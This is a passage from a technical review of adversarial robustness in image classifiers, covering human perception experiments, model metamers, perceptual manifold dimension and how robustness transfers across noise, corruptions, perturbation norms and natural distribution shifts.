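If a robust network responds to what people respond to, a perturbation that changes its answer should often change theirs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using photographs of animals in nine broad categories. They perturbed each photograph to push a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, away from the right answer, using ℓ2 budgets of up to 30. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising the animal. They showed each image for a fifth of a second to 119 people recruited online and asked them to pick one of the nine categories.

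Perturbations made with a standard network had almost no effect on people. Those made with a network adversarially trained at a perturbation budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers at a budget of 30. When perturbations from the same adversarially trained network targeted a category chosen in advance, people picked that category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category had no effect within the same budget.

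This is the best evidence that robustness brings networks closer to people, partly because the perturbations were ten times as large as those used in training. The match was incomplete, since people needed about twice as much perturbation as a second robust network before they were disrupted as often. Training at a larger budget did not always help. The network trained at a budget of 3 had a stronger effect on people than one trained at 1, but it also disrupted their answers more efficiently than one trained at 10.

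At a budget of 30, these perturbations usually change the oracle label, although people do not all agree on the altered images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people differ in how they perceive images on the boundary between two of a network's categories. Any comparison between models and people therefore needs to measure how well people agree with one another.

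### What a network ignores

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether changes that affect a network also affect people, so their experiment could not reveal changes that people notice and the network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by making model metamers. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural photograph at some stage of a network.

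To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the network's activity at one stage for a photograph, then adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced matching activity. Later stages depend only on earlier ones, so the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise the object in the metamer.

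People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every network tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, so exposure to noisier images alone does not explain the benefit. Late-stage metamers from robust networks were still much harder to recognise than photographs, and the scores somewhat overstate how recognisable they were, because people can often pick the right one of 16 categories for a badly distorted image.

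Feather and colleagues explain that the improvement was not guaranteed. Adversarial robustness requires the network to give the same label to images that people cannot tell apart, whereas the metamer test requires people to give the same label to images that the network cannot tell apart. A network could meet the first requirement perfectly and fail the second, for example by labeling every photograph of a cat correctly but also labeling a lot of static as "cat".

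Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, reversed the procedure to measure human metamers directly. They started from a photograph and altered its texture statistics, computed at an early, middle or late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People briefly saw the original and the altered image, then a repeat of one of them, and reported which it was. The experiment adjusted the size of the alteration based on their answers until it reached the limit of what they could detect. People were less sensitive to changes in the early-layer statistics than in the late-layer ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as a poorer match in low-level processing. This is surprising because Feather and colleagues found the mismatch at the late stages, but their experiment tested whether people could name the object, while *MAME* tested whether people could see any difference at all.

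### Everything a network calls a cat

Metamers sample the images that a network treats like one particular photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class:

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

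Here x is an image with D pixel values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so D is 3,072.

Nobody can list such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it. They started from an image of random noise, took a small gradient step that raised the log-probability of the class, clipped any pixel value that had left the range from 0 to 1, and repeated this until the probability passed 0.9. From up to a million such images they calculated the covariance matrix, which records how the pixel values vary together, and its eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along the principal directions. The participation ratio then gives an effective number of dimensions:

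d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, d equals k. If the variances in those k directions are unequal, d is less than k. For example, three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2 effective dimensions.

A standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy had a perceptual manifold of about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, while the natural photographs of a class had about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

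Salvatore and colleagues use this gap to explain adversarial examples. If the images that a network classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is close to one of them. They make the argument precise for a toy manifold, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in image space. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6, on average, to its squared distance from a random image. In simulations with 3,072 dimensions, this squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extended in every direction. The average squared distance between two random images is 512.

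The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds and that these manifolds lie further from a typical image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. The most robust networks' manifolds still had about 250 dimensions, averaged over classes. Samples from four of the 18 networks illustrate these results visually.

| Robust accuracy | Dimensions of the manifold | What the samples look like |
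|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse); higher for other classes | Recognisable for dog and horse |
| 71% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer); higher for other classes | Recognisable for horse, dog and deer |

The second row matters most for judging whether robustness shows that a model learned the intended features. A 2020 network that withstands attack on 43% of test images is much more robust than a standard network, yet the samples it confidently assigns to each class look like static. Even a 2023 network that withstands attack on 71% produced recognisable samples for only a few classes. The directions in which robust networks' samples varied most matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance.

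The results on ImageNet were similar. A standard ResNet-50's manifolds had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs, and the dimension again fell as robust accuracy rose. Samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

To see whether training on fixed class labels caused the problem, Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. They counted an image as belonging to a caption if the similarity score was at least 0.6, about twice the score of a real photograph paired with a vague caption. The manifolds for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had more than 135,000 dimensions, and samples from both looked like noise. The size of the manifold therefore has little to do with how rich or varied the concept is. The test shows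 that the problem is not limited to classifiers, but this CLIP model had no special robustness training, so we don't know how much a robust version would improve.

The figure of 10 dimensions for natural images covers only the photographs in CIFAR-10. People also recognise drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with faint noise in any direction, so a human manifold measured in the same way would probably have more than 10 dimensions. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give only 60–70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly. The typical photograph therefore falls outside their manifolds, which may explain part of the drop in dimension.

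The two confirmed predictions are also less independent than they seem, because a short distance to the manifold almost guarantees a high measured dimension. The search starts from noise and stops at the first image that passes the threshold. If a small change is enough to pass, the samples are still mostly noise, which varies in every direction.

This weakens the claim that high dimension is the underlying cause of adversarial examples, though it doesn't explain away the static that a network calls a cat with 90% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot explain why robust networks' manifolds shrink as a whole. But a network that had stopped responding to faint patterns would also need a larger change to the noise to become confident, so the shrinkage fits both explanations.

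### Images that people can recognise

One could object that noise is an unfair test, because classifiers learn to tell objects apart and their training doesn't cover images without objects. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, addressed this objection by using images with object-like forms that people classify consistently. For every pair of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers), they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one classifier confidently called, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

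Each of the four classifiers agreed with participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance, on images designed to make it and another classifier disagree. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a participant's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with participants stayed at chance even on images that all ten participants labelled the same way.

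The average was at chance partly because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers. A person who disagreed with one had to agree with the other, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. But none of the four stood out, which is informative because in simulations, a classifier that shared people's categories scored about 86% on the same images and lowered the scores of the classifiers it was paired with.

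A fairer estimate comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So robust classifiers share a good deal with people, but they clearly differ from people more than people differ from one another.

Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, so their experiment cannot show whether robustness had narrowed the gap between networks and people. They cite earlier work on smaller images in which people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. This agrees with the results on metamers and perturbations, where robust networks are closer to people than standard ones but still far from matching them.

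### Whether more robustness means a closer match

A difference between standard and adversarially trained networks does not show that each further gain in robustness brings a network closer to human perception. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the robustness of 26 visual models and how recognisable their metamers were to people, but most of it came from the gap between standard and adversarially trained models. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Robustness to common corruptions, measured on ImageNet-C, did not correlate significantly with metamer recognisability (−0.16).

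Reznik and colleagues likewise found that robust accuracy did not predict agreement with people among their 17 classifiers. But all 17 were near the top of a robustness leaderboard, and the researchers could easily have missed a modest relation in such a small, uniform sample. The 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied ranged from no robustness to the best available, which may be one reason their trend was so clear.

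Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using 118 vision models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with primate vision. Some benchmarks compare a model's activity with recordings from visual cortex, some compare its behaviour with people's, and others measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. Hoak and colleagues attacked every model with AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ budgets, the largest being 1/255.

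Average scores were only weakly related to robust accuracy. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and the average task score at most 27%. The average behavioural score explained 7%, and only at the smallest budget. Behavioural benchmarks compare models with people's answers most directly, yet many individual ones correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the larger budgets.

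The benchmarks that did predict robustness concerned texture and shape. Two compare a model's activity with the responses of early visual areas to natural textures. Others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and score how often the model classifies them by shape. These results give some support to the idea that robust networks rely more on shape, as people do. But shape preference alone does not produce human-like perception. Feather and colleagues tested networks that relied more on shape because they had been trained on images with scrambled textures, and found their metamers no more recognisable than those of standard networks.

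Hoak and colleagues also cast doubt on one piece of evidence against a link. Feather and colleagues had compared two networks that seemed equally robust, one with filters that reduce aliasing and one, VOneAlexNet, with a first stage modelled on primary visual cortex. The network with the filters had much more recognisable metamers. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOne models because AutoAttack did not run properly on them, and they suspect that earlier tests overestimated how robust such models are. If so, the two networks may not have been equally robust, and the weak correlation among the 25 adversarially trained models is better evidence than this comparison.

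### Agreement among robust models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped which parts of an image each classifier's output is most sensitive to. The maps from robust classifiers overlapped, even between convolutional networks and transformers, while those from standard classifiers had almost nothing in common. The robust classifiers' maps were also concentrated on meaningful parts of the image.

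Robust networks could agree on where they are sensitive without having converged on the right features. They learned from the same photographs, with the same labels and similar perturbations, so a shortcut that survived this training would be available to all of them. For instance, several classifiers that relied on the background would all be sensitive in the same places.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured both kinds of agreement on one scale, using monkeys instead of people. They used recordings of 100 neurons in each of two macaques, from visual areas involved in recognising objects, made while the animals viewed 3,200 images in eight classes. For each pair of classes, such as cars and boats, they found the direction in the neurons' activity that best separated the two, and did the same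 for the last hidden layer of each network. An image's position along that direction measures how strongly it counts as a car rather than a boat. Within each class, they then correlated the images' positions between one observer (a monkey or a network) and another.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Standard networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
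| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

The nine adversarially trained networks agreed with one another more than the two monkeys agreed with each other, but they agreed with the monkeys no better than standard networks did. Two animals and 200 neurons are a small sample, and objects may not mean the same to a monkey as to a person. Still, every comparison used the same recordings, so the recordings are unlikely to explain the difference between 0.69 and 0.27. Checking one robust network's answers against another's therefore reveals little about whether either matches biological vision.

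Agreement among models is sometimes informative. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, and the metamers those networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. They concluded that much of what a network wrongly ignores is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. A metamer that no other network can identify is therefore a good warning sign that people won't recognise it either.

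Robust networks also don't share a single set of categories that differs from people's. The 17 classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. The test images came from a search for disagreements between robust classifiers, whereas Qian and colleagues used ordinary pictures of objects, on which similarly trained classifiers give similar answers.

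## Whether robustness to one threat carries over to another

Most of the robust networks described so far were trained against one threat model, small norm-bounded perturbations. If they withstand these perturbations because they recognise a cow by its shape, they should also withstand sensor noise, light fog and a move from pasture to beach, which all leave the shape recognisable. Transfer between threat models is therefore an indirect test of whether robustness comes from intended features, and it is easier to measure than the features themselves. Researchers have proved some links between robustness to different threats, observed others only as correlations, and in several cases found almost no link.

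### Adversarial robustness and random noise

The closest link is between small adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a classifier whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at distance d from an image and every point beyond it is an error. Now add an independent random value with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise that part also has standard deviation σ, whichever way the boundary faces. The classifier errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

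d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

A typical ImageNet classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose it misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away from the image. The noise has a typical length of σ√n = 0.1 × 388, or about 39, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise is about 5.5 long and the ratio is 24.

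A network can withstand strong random noise and still fail under a tiny, well-aimed perturbation. A large number of pixels and a small error rate in noise are enough to cause this, even if the decision boundary has an ordinary shape.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicts.

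The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network errs on a share μ < 1/2 of noisy copies, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. To keep a typical noisy copy at least 0.5 away from any error at σ = 0.1, a network would need an error rate of at most Φ(−5), about three in ten million.

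The theorem shows that robustness around noisy images requires high accuracy in noise. The converse does not hold, because a network could be accurate in noise and still have a thin region of errors close to every image. The theorem also covers only noisy copies of a photograph. For the original, the evidence for the link is the measured fit with the formula.

Training experiments mostly suggest that robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations improve together. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, and that training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness. They also found that several published defences that only made gradients useless to an attacker did not improve accuracy on noisy images. One exception to the overall pattern was Mądry and colleagues' network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which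 became robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

The derivation depends on the noise having the same spread in every direction, which isn't true of fog or reduced contrast. Fog adds a smooth haze, and reducing the contrast moves pixels towards grey by amounts that depend on the image. A network's error rate in fog therefore shows where the boundary lies in the directions fog moves an image, but not how close it is in other directions.

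*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes these directions in terms of spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Broad patches of light and dark have low frequencies, and fine texture has high ones. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so a larger share of it is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Many kinds of blur remove high-frequency detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

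Yin and colleagues compared four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10. One of them, AutoAugment, trains on images altered by a learned mixture of transformations, from which they had removed the brightness and contrast changes. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities of each corruption.

| Test images | Standard | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
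| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and lowered it by 17 on fog. Ford and colleagues measured a drop from 86% to 55% under the most severe contrast change.

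To see why, Yin and colleagues added wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noise both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. The researchers then put a fixed filter that removes fine detail in front of a network with no robustness training. This network also did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast.

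Robustness to adversarial perturbations, noise and blur could all improve together because a network has stopped using fine detail, whether or not it has learned anything about the shape of a cow. Improvement on all three therefore doesn't show that the network learned the intended features. Yin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why robust networks have gradients that are easier to interpret. Methods for visualising a network's features often favour low frequencies because the resulting pictures are easier to interpret, and adversarial training may make gradients favour low frequencies too.

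Frequency does not fully explain whether robustness carries over. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog, and its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of a photograph's content.

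Even the overall effect of adversarial training on corruptions depends on the averaging method. Its mean accuracy in the table is 4 points higher than that of standard training. But its mean corruption error, the usual benchmark score, is worse (108, against 100 for the standard network). This score divides a network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error before averaging, so it reflects relative changes. Adversarial training cut glass blur errors from 43% to 20% but raised brightness errors from 5% to 13%, a factor of 2.6.

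Results were similarly uneven in more recent work on certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested such networks on corrupted MNIST digits. Certified training helped with an edge-drawing corruption, adversarial training helped with added stripes, and neither helped with brightness changes. Two methods for achieving the same kind of robustness can therefore help with different corruptions.

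### From one norm to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that just changing how one measures a perturbation can reverse which features are robust. They use the model from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature (+1 or −1) and many faint ones.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent faint features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 on the side of the correct class. Their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary that can change every feature by 0.04 can shift the sum by 400, which cuts this accuracy to 2.3% but hardly affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 adversary has a limit on the total size of its changes across all features. With a limit of 2, it can reverse the strong feature but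 can shift the sum by only 2.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this model no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The strong feature is robust in one norm and the faint features are robust in the other. Since the designers' intentions don't depend on the norm, the robust features can't always be the intended ones.

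The conflict is milder in real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 71.0% accuracy against them but only 16.4% against ℓ1 perturbations. Robustness transferred much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞: a network trained against ℓ1 perturbations had 66.2% accuracy against them and 53.4% against ℓ∞ perturbations. A standard network had 0% accuracy against either attack. Training against both gave 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could pick the more harmful attack for each image, about five points below what Tramèr and Boneh calculate for a network with no trade-off.

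Robustness carried over less well to small rotations and shifts of the image. The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ perturbation and a small rotation with a shift. A network trained against rotations and shifts had no robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. Training against both kinds of attack raised accuracy to 65.7%, but it fell to 56.0% when the attacker blended weaker versions of the two, so robustness to each attack separately may not carry over to a combination of them.

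Robustness can also seem to carry over because the test attack is too weak. Tramèr and Boneh attacked an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 perturbations, and it seemed to keep 78.1% accuracy under a standard gradient attack. Adding attacks that do not use gradients reduced this to 11.3%, little better than a standard network's 8.5%. The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are zero, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push them past the threshold. An ℓ2 attack can push a few of them past it, but below the threshold the gradient cannot be used to choose which ones.

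This network's thresholding works very well against the threat model used in training, but it has nothing to do with what distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

### Attacks that were not part of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer to a wider range of attacks. The researchers trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with each network trained against one of eight attacks at a chosen strength. Six of the attacks formed the "unforeseen" test: ℓ1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and fog and snow that the attacker adjusts to cause errors.

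For each attack, the score is the network's summed accuracy at six attack strengths, divided by the same sum for networks trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. The table gives results for networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, with budgets on the usual 0–255 pixel scale.

| ℓ∞ budget in training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
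|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness transfers, since every adversarially trained network in the table did far better than the standard one on attacks it wasn't trained on. But increasing the training budget from 4 to 16 raised the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowered the unforeseen score by almost 5, so choosing between these networks by ℓ∞ score alone would favor the one that is less robust to unforeseen attacks.

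Between budgets of 4 and 32, the unforeseen score fell by a quarter and ordinary accuracy by about a sixth. Kang and colleagues interpret the drop in the unforeseen score as overfitting to ℓ∞ perturbations. The loss of ordinary accuracy must account for part of that drop, but probably not all of it.

Training against ℓ2 perturbations transferred better, with a best unforeseen score of 50.7. Adding ℓ∞ perturbations to the training doubled the compute but raised this only to 50.9, far below the best specialists, which score above 80 on each attack. *Generalist++* (2025) found a similar limit with common corruptions. Its method combines several learners, each with its own training goal, into one network. Adding an ℓ2-trained learner to an ordinary learner and an ℓ∞-trained one raised accuracy by less than 0.6 points in all eight comparisons on corrupted CIFAR images.

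Networks can also become more robust to unforeseen attacks without adversarial training. Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. These gains were smaller than those from adversarial training, but came without a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

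### From altered images to new photographs

All the changes above start from an existing photograph. For a deployed classifier, performance on photographs that someone else took often matters more. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to study the link between these two kinds of robustness.

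The study first had to account for differences in ordinary accuracy between models. Among 78 standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, almost perfectly (r² of 1.00 after rounding). For ObjectNet, which shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints, r² was 0.95. If scores on corrupted images and on new photographs both rise with ordinary accuracy, the two will correlate even when nothing else connects them. A raw correlation across models may therefore reflect only their differences in ordinary accuracy.

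Effective robustness removes this influence:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the trend among standard models, which predicts acc₂ from acc₁. Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually reach 68% on the new photographs, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 75% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of +7 points. A model with 90% and 76% has −4, although it is more accurate on both tests.

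Taori and colleagues left out the standard models and correlated effective robustness on four sets of new images with robustness to corruptions and with robustness to adversarial attacks.

| New images | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
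| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Two of the eight correlations are moderate, and both are between robustness to corruptions and robustness on still frames from videos. The correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness on ObjectNet is negative, which fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features such as backgrounds. Models showed little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among those more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest gain that Taori and colleagues highlight was 2.1 points. A weak correlation is less informative here because effective robustness hardly varies between models.

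Adversarial robustness did carry over to one natural change, the differences between neighbouring video frames, which are small like adversarial perturbations. On two video datasets, a model was counted as correct only if it was right on every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first dataset and 4.9 on the second. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on these frames than the original ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively. Adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy by more than they gained in robustness.

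A larger exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without that training. Paintings and sculptures lack much of the fine texture of photographs, so this may be another benefit of relying less on fine detail. This result is also the study's best evidence of transfer to images that differ greatly from the training photographs.

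Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work. For example, a model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2. This study predates CLIP, which does unusually well under natural shifts, but a 2022 analysis by Fang and colleagues, cited in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), also found that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the diversity of its training data. That finding does not show whether vision-language models that withstand one threat tend to withstand the others.

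### Corruptions that measure the same thing

A model's average score over many corruptions can overstate how broad its robustness is. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained a separate network on each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and measured how much this improved its robustness to each of the other 14. They call two corruptions overlapping if training on one makes a network more robust to the other. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, overlapped considerably.

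They then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and tested four published methods for improving robustness. All four helped more with the overlapping group. One method, which trains on adversarially chosen noise, reduced the error score by 21 points on the first group and by 5 on the second. A method that improved only the first group, by 20 points, would still improve the benchmark average by almost 11 points.

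Overlap also affects comparisons between benchmarks. If two benchmarks both include several kinds of noise and blur, they will tend to rank models similarly, even if the rankings from their other tests would differ. The similarity is then mostly evidence that both benchmarks measure sensitivity to damaged texture.

Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15. One covers the border of the image with a uniform colour, and the other covers a square inside it. Three of the four methods made networks worse on both, by 3 to 9 points. The fourth, AugMix, made them slightly better on the border corruption and no different on the square. People have little trouble recognising a photograph with its border covered, so a network that had learned to use the same features as people should not have got worse on that corruption.

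### Adversarial robustness on shifted data

Adversarial robustness guarantees good performance on changed data when the change is small enough. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) proves a bound on a model's error for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. This distance measures how far the images in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

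The reasoning is simplest when there is a limit on how far any single image can move. Suppose each new image is an original image moved by at most a distance r, with the same correct label. If a model classifies 70% of the original images correctly under every perturbation of size at most r, it must classify at least 70% of the new images correctly, because each new image is an original image with one of those perturbations applied.

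Most natural shifts are much larger than the perturbation budgets used in training. Replacing the pasture behind a cow with a beach changes a large part of the image, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the new photograph.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks that withstand perturbations of familiar images also withstand perturbations of shifted ones, using 23 shifts in the data and six attacks that had not been part of training. Across 706 models, robustness to perturbations was much lower on shifted data, but a linear function of robustness on familiar data predicted it almost perfectly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had found a similar trend, but only for three shifts and among 39 models with similar architectures.

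This strong correlation is compatible with the weak ones that Taori and colleagues found. They compared robustness to perturbations with accuracy on new photographs, after subtracting the effect of ordinary accuracy. *OODRobustBench* compares robustness to perturbations on one set of images with robustness to perturbations on another. Its linear trend resembles the one among standard models in that it predicts how models will rank on the new data, even though they all do worse on it.

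Robustness can fall severely when an attacker is free to start from any image. *Better the Devil You Know* (2019) reports attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that started from images unlike those in the training set. These attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer up to four times as often as attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images. Training had made the networks robust near images like those in CIFAR-10, but much less robust farther away.

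### Looking for a shared cause

If networks were robust because they had learned the intended features, we would expect training against one threat to usually help with others, including changes that look nothing like those used in training. We would also expect different kinds of robustness to stay positively correlated after subtracting ordinary accuracy.

In the data, threats fall into related groups. Models that are robust to small perturbations also tend to be robust to noise, many kinds of blur and changes between neighbouring video frames. A larger distance to the decision boundary and less use of fine detail would explain most of this. But training against small perturbations often reduces robustness to fog and contrast changes and barely improves robustness to rotations, and robustness to small perturbations has a weak negative correlation with performance on ObjectNet. Ordinary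 accuracy is a second shared cause, and it makes almost all scores rise together unless its effect is subtracted.

Most of these experiments trained networks against a particular threat, which makes them an imperfect test. A network trained this way may learn a narrow solution, like the threshold on MNIST, even if networks that had learned the intended features for other reasons would be robust to many threats at once. More varied training does transfer more widely. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, although its designers had tuned it only for ordinary accuracy. It might have led the network to learn better features, or it might just have covered more kinds of change.

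Passing several related robustness tests provides little more evidence than passing one. A network that identifies cows by a large, smooth patch of grass, like the background classifier in the earlier example, could pass tests with small perturbations, noise, blur and neighbouring video frames. Once a network has passed one of these tests, passing the others does little to show whether it relies on the grass or the cow.

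Some of the agreement between tests may come from the images. Tramèr and Boneh found that their networks trained against several attacks tended to withstand either all of the attacks or none on a given image, and they suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly. A clear photograph of a cow in a pasture, for example, might be easy both for a network that uses the cow and for one that uses the grass.

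## Robustness training and reliance on spurious features

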